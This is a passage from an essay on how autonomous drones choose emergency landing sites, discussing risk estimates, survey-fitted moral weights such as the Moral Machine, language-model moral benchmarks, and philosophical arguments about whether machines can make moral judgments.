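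*Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation* sorts the image into six levels of risk, and whoever decides which level each label belongs to is ranking harms. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (2025) counts a landing as a success only if the landing area has no high-risk pixels. If the designers had wrongly classed playgrounds as low-risk, the test would count a landing there as a success and wouldn't reveal the mistake.

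Even a standard statistic can include a value judgment. Hua and colleagues tried five language models for inspecting landing sites. On the Potsdam images, 97% of the sites that Claude Opus 4.6 accepted were suitable, but it rejected about half of the suitable ones. They chose ByteDance's Doubao, which accepted more bad sites and rejected fewer good ones, because it had the highest average F1 score. That score counts both errors equally, but accepting a bad site may be more serious if there are people on it.

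When a system uses a language model, some of its priorities are written in the prompt. Ortiz and colleagues' prompt requires a site to be flat and clear of people and obstructions, and requires the model to always choose one, but it doesn't mention people under a roof. The researchers say that GPT-5 overrode an explicit instruction to avoid highways, but the prompts in their appendix contain no such instruction. They also describe the last failed run as a decision to protect the birds, although the model's explanation mentions only the danger of a collision.

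The "correct" answers in a benchmark also depend on people's judgment. *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026), which combines learned labels with logical rules, chose a safe landing point in 61 of 72 simulated scenes, compared with 37 to 57 for four other systems. A point counted as safe if it was inside a zone that people had marked beforehand. Ortiz and colleagues judged each landing by what was visible on the surface, so a landing on a weak roof above a classroom would have counted as safe.

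Nguyen Thuan, Peña Queralta and Westerlund (2023) set out explicit priorities for landing near people in *Vision-based Safe Autonomous UAV Docking with Panoramic Sensors*. A learned system uses an upward-facing camera on the landing pad to detect nearby people and estimate their positions. If someone is within 3 m, the drone hovers. If it can't keep hovering, it lands at the point within 1 m of its current position that has the greatest total distance from all the detected people. It must also stay at least half a metre from each of them. The drone behaved as intended in indoor tests with one and two people.

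Because the rule is a short formula, anyone can check what it does. Suppose one person is 1 m east of the hovering drone and two others stand together 2.5 m to the west. Moving east takes the drone away from two people and towards only one, so the total increases. The drone lands about 0.65 m from the nearest person, closer than the 1 m at which it started.

Nguyen Thuan and colleagues saw that the nearest person might need more protection, so they added a setting that gives more weight to people close to the drone. At the highest value they show, the drone in this example would land nearly 2 m from the first person and about 1.6 m from the other two. They left the setting at zero in their test flights. This one setting therefore determines whom the drone lands closest to, but it is at least explicit.

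### Three kinds of error

A learned system can fail to see a person, misjudge how dangerous a site is, or weigh the harms wrongly. Suppose the drone over the town should land where expected casualties are lowest. It might choose the park because it fails to see a child lying in the shade, or the road because it is empty now, though traffic will soon arrive. It might also judge the risks correctly but reject the roof, which is strong and has nobody under it, because landing there would wreck the drone.

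| What happens | Park | Road | Roof | Landing place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The estimates and the rule are sound | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Roof |
| The software misses the child | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Park |
| The software assumes the road will stay empty | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Road |
| The rule counts a wrecked drone as 0.1 casualties | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | Road |

In the second and third rows, the drone follows the same sound rule as in the first but still endangers someone. Protecting the child in the park requires a better camera or better training data, not a better rule. In the last row, the software is right about everything on the ground, so the value placed on the drone has to change.

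The drone lands on the road in the last two rows, so an investigator would need its recorded estimates to tell which error occurred. A language model may not leave such a record. In one of the runs that ended on a highway, GPT-5 wrote "Risk remains from potential oncoming traffic" but still ranked the highway first because the alternatives had too many obstacles. Its explanation doesn't include a probability, so it is hard to tell whether it underestimated the chance of a car or gave too much weight to obstacles that mainly threaten the drone.

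Ortiz and colleagues propose changing the prompt so that the model treats roads as riskier than roofs. This would probably help in either case. But unless the engineers know which error they have corrected, they can't be confident about how the model will treat a railway line, which is also flat and is empty except when a train passes.

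## Training a machine on human moral answers

A designer who counts a wrecked drone as 0.1 casualties needs a basis for that figure. One option is to ask many people to choose between landing sites and have a model infer the figure from their choices. Researchers have tried this with self-driving cars, and some have argued that the resulting models could make real decisions.

### Fitting weights to people's choices

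In the simplest version, the model gives each landing site a score. It multiplies each feature of the site, such as the expected deaths, by a weight and adds up the results. The logistic formula then turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a person would choose site A over site B:

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a chance of 0.5, and the chance approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

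Software fits the weights by searching for the values that make people's recorded choices most probable. Suppose two sites are identical except that one is at a school, and 73 out of 100 people choose the other. A site that leads by one point has a 0.73 probability of being chosen, so being at a school lowers a site's score by 1 point. If people also avoid an extra 0.01 expected deaths 73% of the time, a whole expected death lowers the score by 100 points.

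The model can now compare two sites that nobody in the survey saw:

| Site | Expected deaths | School | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | No | −(100 × 0.02) | −2 |
| B | 0.015 | Yes | −(100 × 0.015) − 1 | −2.5 |

A scores half a point higher, so the model predicts that about 62% of people would choose it, since 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.5) is 0.62. A drone would probably go to the site with the higher score, so it would choose A every time. In a thousand such emergencies, that would cause about 20 deaths instead of 15.

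The extra deaths might reflect a real belief, such as that children deserve more protection. The drone would then indirectly favour children over adults, which Rule 9 of the German ethics commission forbids. But people might also have avoided the school because they assumed it would be crowded, even though the expected deaths already include everyone on the site. The model would learn the same weights in both cases, and in the second it would be counting the same danger twice.

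The weights can also reflect how many people agree rather than how much they care. Nearly everyone would rather land a drone on bare ground than on a flowerpot. If 99% chose the bare ground, the formula would give a flowerpot a weight of about 4.6 points, the same as 0.046 expected deaths. Questions that compare flowerpots directly with danger to people would expose the mistake, but only if somebody thinks to ask them. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, make a similar point about choosing patients for kidney transplants. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much.

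### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection of such choices comes from a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Moral Machine experiment*. The website showed users a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could carry straight on or swerve, and either choice would kill a group of one to five characters. In each session, users saw 13 dilemmas and clicked on the outcome they preferred in each. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were people or pets, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

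About 2.3 million people took part, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. They made 39.61 million decisions in 233 countries and territories. Their strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for saving women over men, fit people over less fit people, and executives over homeless people.

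When users chose between a young group and an old group, they saved the young about three times in four. The probability of saving young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of saving old ones.

Users had to pick one group or the other, with no option to treat them equally, so the result doesn't show that most people want a car to consider age. Someone who thought age was irrelevant could only choose at random or go by some other factor. If 51% of users had chosen at random and 49% had always saved the young, the result would have been the same. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally came from the trolley-style questions.

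The users were also self-selected, since they chose to visit the website. Awad and colleagues think these users resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who might be the first to use driverless cars. They warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what society wants.

### Letting the survey vote

Noothigattu and colleagues used the website's data, about 18 million choices from 1.3 million people, to build a system that could make decisions. They fitted a separate set of 23 weights to each person's choices. They used a normal curve instead of the logistic formula, so a lead of half a point gives a probability of 0.69, not 0.62, but the idea is the same. A car can't run 1.3 million models in an emergency, so they averaged the weights into a single set. The software then scores the available options and picks the one with the highest score.

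Averaging voters' models can change which option wins. In an invented example, three voters choose between a road and a park. The road leads by 0.7 points in two of their models, and the park leads by 2 points in the third. Under these models, the voters would choose the road with probabilities of 0.76, 0.76 and 0.02. These average 0.51, so the road narrowly wins a vote. But the park leads by an average of 0.2 points, so the park wins under the combined model.

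Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often averaging the individual models would change the result of a vote among them. In 3,000 test cases, the combined model agreed with a simulated vote 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% of the time when there were ten. These percentages don't measure how often the system is morally right.

It also doesn't show whether each person's model was accurate. Each person had answered only about 14 questions, fewer than the number of weights in their model. In a separate test with artificial voters and only ten features, the fitted models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 answers per voter, and 92.4% of the time after 100.

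Noothigattu and colleagues intended the system as a last resort, for when a car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it. They also questioned whether sex and profession should affect who lives, and admitted that the data leave out probabilities and degrees of harm.

### Delphi

The Moral Machine covers only one kind of accident. Delphi, a language model from 2021, was built to answer moral questions about everyday life in general. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes its training data, which contained 1.7 million judgments on matters such as relationships, work and social prejudice. Paid online workers had supplied the judgments for earlier research projects, and Delphi's developers combined them unchanged.

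Delphi takes a situation described in ordinary words and returns a verdict, such as "it's bad". It has no short list of weights that anyone could inspect. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat and colleagues object that some of these verdicts aren't moral. Delphi's answer to "Drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" was that it's bad, which is medical advice. Its answer to "Drinking coffee if you're Mormon" was "you shouldn't", which presumably reflects a religious rule.

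A drone could have the same problem. "It's bad to land on a wet roof" might mean that the drone could slip off and break, or that it could fall on someone. If the training data don't distinguish between these meanings, the drone may treat a danger to itself as a reason to land near people.

Talat and colleagues also doubt that anyone can say what would make a collection of moral situations representative. Pollsters can at least match a sample of voters to the population by age and income, but there is no census of moral situations to compare a data set with. A data set about everyday life presumably includes many conflicts between flatmates and very few aircraft emergencies.

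### What language models choose

Newer language models will often give a verdict on a crash without being fitted to a survey like the Moral Machine. They are trained on enormous amounts of text, including plenty of moral opinion. Researchers can describe the Moral Machine's dilemmas to them in words and estimate how much each factor affects their answers, as Awad and colleagues did for people.

In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3. Most answered 10,000 or 50,000 cases each. The figures below show how much more often people and GPT-4 saved the first group than the second. A figure of 0.6 means they saved the first group 80% of the time, and a negative figure means they saved the second group more often.

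| Comparison | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | Over 0.9 |
| People over pets | 0.6 | Over 0.9 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.2 | −0.1 |

GPT-4's preferences were mostly in the same direction as people's, but much stronger. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto worry that such rigid preferences could lead to poor decisions in complicated real situations.

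Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, found the same tendency when they tested 19 models in 107 languages. Only three models, all versions of Meta's Llama 3 or 3.1, scored below 0.6 on a scale from 0 (a perfect match with people) to 2.45 (the worst possible). GPT-4o Mini did badly, partly because it always saved people over animals, while human answers varied.

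Jin and colleagues count this as poor alignment, but it would be an odd criticism of a drone. By the table's figures, a drone that matched the survey perfectly would save the pet instead of the person about one time in five. Copying the spread of human answers makes sense for a model meant to simulate a population, but a drone has to make one decision, and most people would presumably want it to save the person every time.

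Being close to the human average also isn't always good because people's preferences conflict with Rule 9, which requires ignoring age, sex, fitness and status. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto measure a model's distance from people by squaring its difference from them on each of the nine factors, adding the squares and taking the square root. People's preferences on the four factors in Rule 9 are about 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so a model that ignored those factors but otherwise copied people exactly would have a distance of about 0.62. The closest real model, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, had a distance of 0.6, so the measure would rate the two about equally.

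In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine AI models and found significant biases involving protected characteristics in all of them. The direction of the bias depended on the model and the dilemma.

### Bigger models, updates and wording

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 versions of models, with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models tended to be closer to the human average. The distance D shrinks with the number of parameters S roughly as

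D ∝ S^−0.10

so a model ten times as large is about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially the smaller ones.

This is a problem for drones, because a model small enough to run on board is likely to be further from the human average, and a small model that reasons at length may take too long. But being close to the average doesn't make a model's judgment good, and Takemoto acknowledges that the measure doesn't represent a universal moral standard. A large model could be closer partly because it copies people's preference for saving the young.

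Updates can change a model's choices much more abruptly. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that two early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians (−0.7), while a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). If an air taxi relied on this model to choose between its passengers and someone on a footpath, a routine software update could reverse its decision. Across all the models they tested, newer versions didn't reliably match people's choices more closely.

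Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models were highly sensitive to wording changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about the moral judgments of language models "cannot be upheld". Bin Ahmad and Takemoto's prompts used "Case 1" and "Case 2", so the criticism applies to their exact figures. In a later paper, Takemoto accepts that other prompts might change the numbers but expects the overall trend to hold.

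Jin and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders to avoid order effects. They also reworded their questions in five ways for two of the Llama models. In 76% of cases, at least four of the five versions produced the same answer. That is moderately consistent, but in the other 24% two or more versions produced a different answer from the rest, which is a lot of inconsistency for a decision about where to crash.

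Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked at a different kind of inconsistency. They gave the same 22 dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and 285 people representative of the US population. The models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing. In a second study with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", regardless of what "no" meant in the question. According to PsyPost, both biases persisted in everyday dilemmas from an online forum, while people's answers stayed fairly stable.

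A model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should the drone turn away from the park and land on the road?" and "Should the drone stay on course for the park?" The preference for doing nothing is just as worrying, because it would keep Foot's pilot on course for the more crowded area.

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, a 2026 study of ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, gave the models exactly the same questions that people had answered. This made the comparison direct, but the format of the questions could still have affected the answers, which the researchers checked separately. When a model replied that it had no moral preferences, they told it to choose anyway. Answers given under that instruction may not predict what the model would do on a drone, where its prompt would be different.

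Almost all of the models Takemoto tested came out in 2024 or 2025, and the other large comparisons used models from 2024 or earlier. Companies have released much more capable models since then. Takemoto's trend suggests that larger models would be closer to the human average, but because the trend reversed in Gemini, a designer would have to test the particular version the drone uses.

### From what people choose to what is right

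Even a model that predicted human answers perfectly would show the drone's designer only what people choose, not what the drone ought to do. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) makes this objection to using the Moral Machine as a benchmark, arguing that doing so treats survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. A system could match the survey closely and still be wrong if the people in the survey were wrong.

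One problem is that people in different countries disagree. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three groups. The group that includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan had a much weaker preference for saving the young. The group that includes Latin America and France had a stronger preference for saving the young, but a much weaker preference for saving people over pets.

Such differences could change where a drone lands. In the worked example, the school lowered site B's score by 1 point and the drone chose site A. If people in another country cared less about protecting children and the school lowered the score by only 0.3 points, site B would score −1.8 and the drone would land at the school, even though the facts on the ground were the same. One country might be mistaken, but the survey can't show which.

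Some differences in people's answers seem to reflect their circumstances more than moral insight. In countries with more economic inequality, people were more inclined to save high-status characters. A drone trained on their answers might steer away from a business district and towards a homeless shelter, and the country's inequality would be a poor justification for that choice.

Still, Awad and colleagues are right that the countries agreed on quite a lot. The preferences for saving people over animals and more lives over fewer appeared in all three groups, though they varied in strength. A drone that relied only on those two preferences would avoid most of the controversy, but engineers could have written them as rules without surveying 2.3 million people.

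People's answers also depend on how a question describes the act. As *A moral Turing test* notes, they are less willing to push someone onto the tracks than to divert a trolley towards someone, even when the number of deaths is the same. The question "Where would you crash the drone?" might therefore get different answers from "Where should the software send it?" Some of these differences may be justified, since pushing a person onto the tracks uses them as a means, but others may be accidents of wording. A model fitted to the answers will learn both kinds.

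What people say may also differ from what they would do. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) found that more people killed one person to save many when acting out a dilemma in virtual reality than endorsed doing so when only judging the case. However, in *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) compared virtual reality with written surveys for traffic dilemmas and found that the method had little influence on people's decisions. The traffic study is closer to the drone's problem, so written answers may be a reasonable guide to what people would do in a simulator, though neither study tested people in a real emergency.

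If people's answers to moral dilemmas differed from what they do in real emergencies, it isn't obvious that a drone should copy what they do. A pilot with three seconds to act may panic or freeze, while people deciding beforehand have time to think. But someone answering 13 dilemmas on a website may not have thought very hard either.

### Cases unlike the training data

The Moral Machine survey is about cars, and the weights can't account for how a falling drone differs. In the survey, the car has two options, and what happens to everyone under each is certain. A drone may have dozens of possible landing places, each with a small chance of hurting someone.

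A model fitted to certain deaths can give badly distorted results when it is applied to small risks. For example, a model fitted to car crashes might add 1 penalty point for each death and subtract half a point from the total if the victims are somewhere they shouldn't be. When deaths are certain, hitting two people crossing illegally adds up to 1.5 points and hitting one person crossing legally adds up to 1, so the car still hits the smaller group. The discount affects the choice only between groups of the same size.

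Suppose the same model has to choose between a field with trespassers, where landing carries 0.4 expected deaths, and a public footpath, where it carries 0.01. After the discount of 0.5, the field's penalty is −0.1 points, while the footpath's is 0.01. The drone therefore lands among the trespassers, although the field is forty times as dangerous. Multiplying the discount by the risk would fix this error, but the designers would first have to notice it.

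People's preferences may also change when the outcome is uncertain. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which people wanted a self-driving car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not this was best for everyone. Most of us know that rule from driving, and it makes a car predictable. A drone that is losing power has no lane to stay in and can't hover for long. The nearest equivalent might be to descend straight down, which could land it on a crowd.

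A better survey would ask about real landing sites, with probabilities and a map, but it would still miss some cases. For example, if it left out the time of day, the model in the worked example would avoid an empty school at midnight even if landing at another site added up to 0.01 expected deaths.

### The value of public agreement

Defenders of these methods can accept that the majority is sometimes wrong. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that philosophers have argued about moral principles for centuries without settling them. A car or drone will need a decision before philosophers agree, and an approximation that society accepts may be the best available. The researchers also expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out in a large group.

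Combining many people's answers corrects some mistakes, but not those that most people share. Suppose a question has a right answer and 1,001 people each have a 60% chance of finding it independently. The majority will almost certainly be right. But if a common misunderstanding reduces each person's chance to 45%, the majority will be right less than once in a thousand times, and adding more voters makes this worse. People who routinely misread small probabilities would make this kind of shared error about landing sites.

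Awad and colleagues give a more practical reason. Even if experts agreed on what a driverless car should do, their work would be useless if the public rejected it and refused to use the cars. Awad and colleagues think designers therefore need to know public opinion, though it shouldn't necessarily have the final say.

This argument changes for drones, because people can refuse to buy a driverless car but can't easily refuse to have a delivery drone fly over their house. Companies might therefore get away with ignoring them. But people who can't opt out of a risk have a stronger claim to be asked about it. Asking treats them as people with a say in their own safety, which is valuable even if they don't find the right answer. An engineer who chooses the weights privately doesn't treat them that way, however good the choice is.

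A small survey of the people affected may work better than a huge survey of strangers. Noothigattu and colleagues mention a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff compared possible deliveries, and many answered up to 100 questions. The resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. A town could ask residents, the drone operator and the fire service to compare actual landing sites.

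The vote could still be unfair. In the earlier example of the town, the 95,000 people in the centre could vote to send every failing aircraft to the outskirts with little thought for the 5,000 who live there. Noothigattu and colleagues hope to add ethical and legal principles that take priority, so that the vote decides only what they leave open. One such principle could be a limit on the yearly risk to any one resident, though someone would have to set that limit without relying on the same vote.

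## Whether a learned system can make a moral judgment

A drone whose priorities came from a fair vote might only be applying other people's moral judgments. Whether it could make its own depends partly on what counts as a moral judgment. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment*, an essay about general-purpose AI, describes a moral judgment as one about what is right or good, in a sense that doesn't reduce to anything else. "The drone ought not to land in the park" fits this description, but "Landing in the park carries 0.5 expected casualties" doesn't, because it only predicts what will happen.

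Two failing drones could land in the same empty field for different reasons. One flies there because it is the only site on its map. The other compares the field with a park, a road and a roof, and chooses the field because it estimates that nobody is likely to get hurt there. Someone watching from the road would see two identical landings, so if only the second drone made a moral judgment, the drones must differ in some way that the watcher missed.

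### Three claims about the comparing drone

People who say that a machine can make moral judgments may mean that it gives acceptable answers, that it responds to moral reasons, or that it is a full moral agent. A drone gives acceptable answers if it lands where a competent and decent pilot might have landed. It responds to moral reasons if it lands in a field because landing elsewhere would endanger people. A full moral agent could also conclude that its priorities were wrong, and would be accountable for acting on that conclusion.

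Both drones landed in an acceptable place. If a playgroup had arrived in the field before the emergency, the map drone would have landed among the children, while the comparing drone would have gone somewhere else, as long as its camera detected them. Whether a drone responds to reasons therefore depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances, which a single landing can't show.

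A drone that responds to reasons won't always make better choices, though. Suppose people are in the field in 10 of 1,000 emergencies. The map drone lands among them every time. The comparing drone detects them 9 times, but in 100 of the other emergencies it mistakes bushes for people and lands on the road, where it has a 1 in 5 chance of hitting a car. Its false alarms would cause about 20 collisions, while its correct detections would prevent 9 landings among people. Residents might reasonably prefer the map drone, even though it doesn't take people into account.

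"Responding to a reason" can also have a very weak sense, in which even a smoke alarm does it. The alarm responds to smoke, which is a reason for people to leave the building, but nobody thinks the smoke is a reason for the alarm. The comparing drone's choice clearly depends on the danger to people. Most critics of moral machines accept this but deny that the danger is a reason for the drone.

### Whether rules can capture moral judgment

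In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against autonomous weapons. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post about their paper, sets out one of them in three steps:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
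2. Moral judgment isn't codifiable.
3. So a machine can't exercise moral judgment.

Purves and colleagues barely defend the first step, because they take it as obvious that robots run on step-by-step instructions. For the next step they rely on other philosophers. John McDowell argued that however subtle a moral code is, there will be cases where applying it mechanically strikes us as wrong. Dennis and Fisher's smart home, which would have left people in a burning house because turning on the lights uses electricity, is a good example. Jonathan Dancy went further, arguing that people judge each case by its particular features, without general principles. Others think applying a principle already requires moral judgment. For instance, a rule against landing near vulnerable people doesn't settle whether a queue outside a pharmacy counts.

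Adding exceptions to a machine's rules may not help. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines a programmer who tries to keep a machine from making people suffer by telling it not to make them cry. But vaccinating a child is right even if the child cries. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine will still be following a stand-in for what matters, and will go wrong in the next case nobody thought of.

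Philosophical Disquisitions objects that the argument ignores machine learning. Programmers can write rules for finding patterns in examples and let the machine derive its own principles. Drones already recognise people this way.

I think this reply succeeds, at least against the argument as it stands.

If "codifiable" means that people could write the principles down, a learned system doesn't need moral judgment to be codifiable, and the first step fails. Purves and colleagues could answer that a learned system is still a program, since after training it consists of a long list of numbers and instructions for combining them. But McDowell was writing about rules that a thoughtful person might draw up, not a billion numbers that nobody can read, so his argument doesn't show that no program could reach the verdicts of a sensible person.

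Passamonti (2024) argues in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* for a limit that would also apply to systems that learn. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Passamonti concludes that machines that infer their moral principles from the bottom up can't compute human-like moral reasoning.

This doesn't seem to affect a drone comparing four landing sites, because the drone doesn't need a method that settles every moral question. Programmers can make it stop after ten seconds and take the best site it has found, just as people stop deliberating when they run out of time.

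Learning therefore avoids the objection about rules, but it only changes how a machine gets its priorities. It doesn't obviously give the machine reasons of its own, a life, or feelings, which are what the remaining objections are about.

### Acting for the right reasons

The other argument by Purves and colleagues applies even to a machine that chooses as well as any human:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death should act for the right reasons.
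2. A machine can't act for the right reasons.
3. So armies shouldn't leave such decisions to machines, even if the machines choose well.

Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the main example from Purves and colleagues. A sociopath joins the army of a country that is defending itself against invasion. He follows orders, kills only enemy soldiers and uses no more force than the rules allow, but he does not care about the suffering he causes. Purves and colleagues think that anyone who objects to sending him to war should object equally to sending a machine.

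Now suppose he is a pilot who lands his failing aeroplane in the empty field because he is following the manual. The people in the park are as safe as they would be with a pilot who cared about them. They might still worry about his next emergency, which the manual may not cover. But that worry is about where he will land, and it would disappear if they were certain he would always choose as a caring pilot would. The remaining objection would be that he deserves less credit.

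Purves and colleagues think that a person's reasons for acting affect more than how much credit they deserve. They borrow an example in which someone gives Mary flowers, either to cheer her up or to make her boyfriend jealous. The flowers are the same, but only the first gift is generous. Mary could reasonably care about the motive, because a gift expresses how the giver regards her. An emergency landing doesn't usually express anything to the people in the park, so they have less reason to care about the motive behind it.

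People on the ground have much more reason to care about how often a pilot makes mistakes than about whether it has moral judgment. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a soldier who has sound moral judgment but picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that has no moral judgment but picks the wrong target 5% of the time. If a caring pilot endangered someone in 20 out of 100 emergency landings and a machine did so in 5, most people on the ground would presumably choose the machine.

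Simpson (2024) argues in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* that the case against autonomous weapons is unsound. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins defend a version of that case in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, but acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a soldier.

The argument is probably weaker for civil drones. Purves and colleagues tried to exempt driverless cars because the cars have a peaceful purpose and rarely make lethal decisions, and a delivery drone could claim the same exemption. Dombrovszki doubts that rarity helps, since nobody has said how many lethal decisions are acceptable. He also points out that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, so a fair comparison should count only the people each machine kills wrongly. Purves and colleagues didn't insist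 on the exemption, and wrote that perhaps "no autonomous system could meet this bar".

A machine's lack of motives could be an advantage. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that weapons that can't act for the wrong reasons are preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. A pilot might steer away from a district because it is rich, or endanger people on the ground because he fears losing his employer's aircraft. Software has no such motives, but it can still carry out somebody else's. If a company counts a wrecked drone as 0.1 casualties to save money, the drone will endanger people for that bad reason.

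Dombrovszki objects that Purves and colleagues overlook the intentions of the machines' developers. The two drones look more alike when those intentions are included. The map drone's operator presumably stored the field because it is usually empty. That is a good reason, though the operator applied it before the flight. The designers of the comparing drone may have had the same reason for making it count people.

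A system that learned its priorities from a survey may be worse off than either. If a resident asks why it deducts one point for a school, the only answer may be that this number fitted a million people's clicks. None of those people chose the number, and the engineers may have no view about it. So although learning helped with the objection about rules, it can make it harder to find anyone who had the right reason.

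### Whether a moral judgment needs a person behind it

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks moral problems differ from engineering problems in a way that rules out moral machines. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam asks the doctors not to intervene further, his father will probably die, and his father's organs could save three people. Otherwise, his father will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Adam can't decide, so he consults a phone app that predicts what a panel of ethics experts would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps well that night.

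Brian uses an app to work out the compound interest on a mortgage, and Charles lets a recommended garage diagnose his car. Neither seems foolish, but Adam does. Sparrow's explanation is that anyone could have done Brian's sum for him, whereas Adam's decision is his own. If Adam comes to regret it, he will regret what he did, and knowing that the app was the best available won't console him.

From this Sparrow builds an argument that runs roughly as follows:

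1. A moral decision belongs to a particular person, who can't escape responsibility for it by taking advice.
2. The weight of a moral view depends partly on the life and character of the person who holds it.
3. A machine has no such life, and we can't make sense of its feeling remorse.
4. So a machine can't make moral decisions, or give moral advice with any authority.

He observes that a sentiment can be profound coming from an admirable person and banal on a tea towel. That is also why he thinks training data can't help. Researchers might collect thousands of moral verdicts, but the collection would leave out the people who made them. He doesn't accept that there is any body of ethical truths for a machine to learn from.

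Adam's case is unusually personal because the patient is his father. A company that sets landing priorities for thousands of drones is deciding about strangers, who should want priorities that don't depend on who wrote them. A resident who asks why drones may land on her street needs an argument she can check, and the engineer's personal history wouldn't strengthen it. Much of the drone's task is also closer to Brian's sum than to Adam's decision, since anyone with the right data could work out whether the roof will hold.

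Still, someone has to decide how much a risk to a passenger counts against a risk to a person on a footpath, and Sparrow seems right that they can't pass that decision to an app. In his view, the designers or users of a machine face the moral dilemmas and are responsible even for situations they didn't anticipate. The operator therefore made a moral decision by storing the site, and the designers of the comparing drone made one by deciding how it should weigh the harms, but neither drone made one in the field.

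Sparrow's claim that machines will never be different is less convincing. He thinks we recognise remorse in people's faces, bodies and voices, and that nothing a machine outputs could remove our doubt about what is going on inside it. But we can recognise remorse in a letter from someone we have never met. He would reply that we know the writer is a human being with a life like ours. That may be true, but it means we give the writer the benefit of the doubt for being human, and a machine could never earn that by anything it did.

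A machine can still give acceptable answers. Sparrow accepts that some machines will have better consequences than others, and that their choices can convey more or less respect for people.

### Whether a moral agent has to feel anything

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, bases her objection on sentience, which she defines as the capacity to experience at least pleasure and pain. She borrows the idea of a zombie from the philosophy of mind. A zombie is an imaginary creature that has the same body as a person and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and protect vulnerable people without feeling any empathy, and could hurt them without feeling any guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms are partly like this, since they do some of what we do and feel nothing. Her argument has four steps:

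1. A moral agent acts on moral reasons and is answerable to others.
2. Only a being that can feel is able to care about harm, and so to treat it as a reason.
3. Algorithms don't feel anything.
4. So algorithms aren't moral agents.

She gives the example of a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. The robot is following an instruction. The person's aching arms aren't its reason for offering, because it doesn't know what an aching arm feels like. By the same reasoning, a drone that ranks people above property has a list with people at the top, but it doesn't value them.

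Moor distinguishes explicit ethical agents from full ones, which are also conscious. Véliz rejects this distinction because she thinks that nothing can identify a moral problem and respond to it adequately without feeling. On her view, the drone that compares its options would presumably be in the same category as the show drones that shut down at the geofence, as a machine whose makers had ethics in mind.

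She supports the link between feeling and morality with the case of psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments but show no real guilt. This suggests that intelligence alone isn't enough for morality, but the implications for a drone are less clear. A psychopath is often dangerous because he has selfish aims and no guilt to restrain them, while a simple landing program has only the aims its designers gave it. That is less certain for a language model, because training may leave it with tendencies nobody intended.

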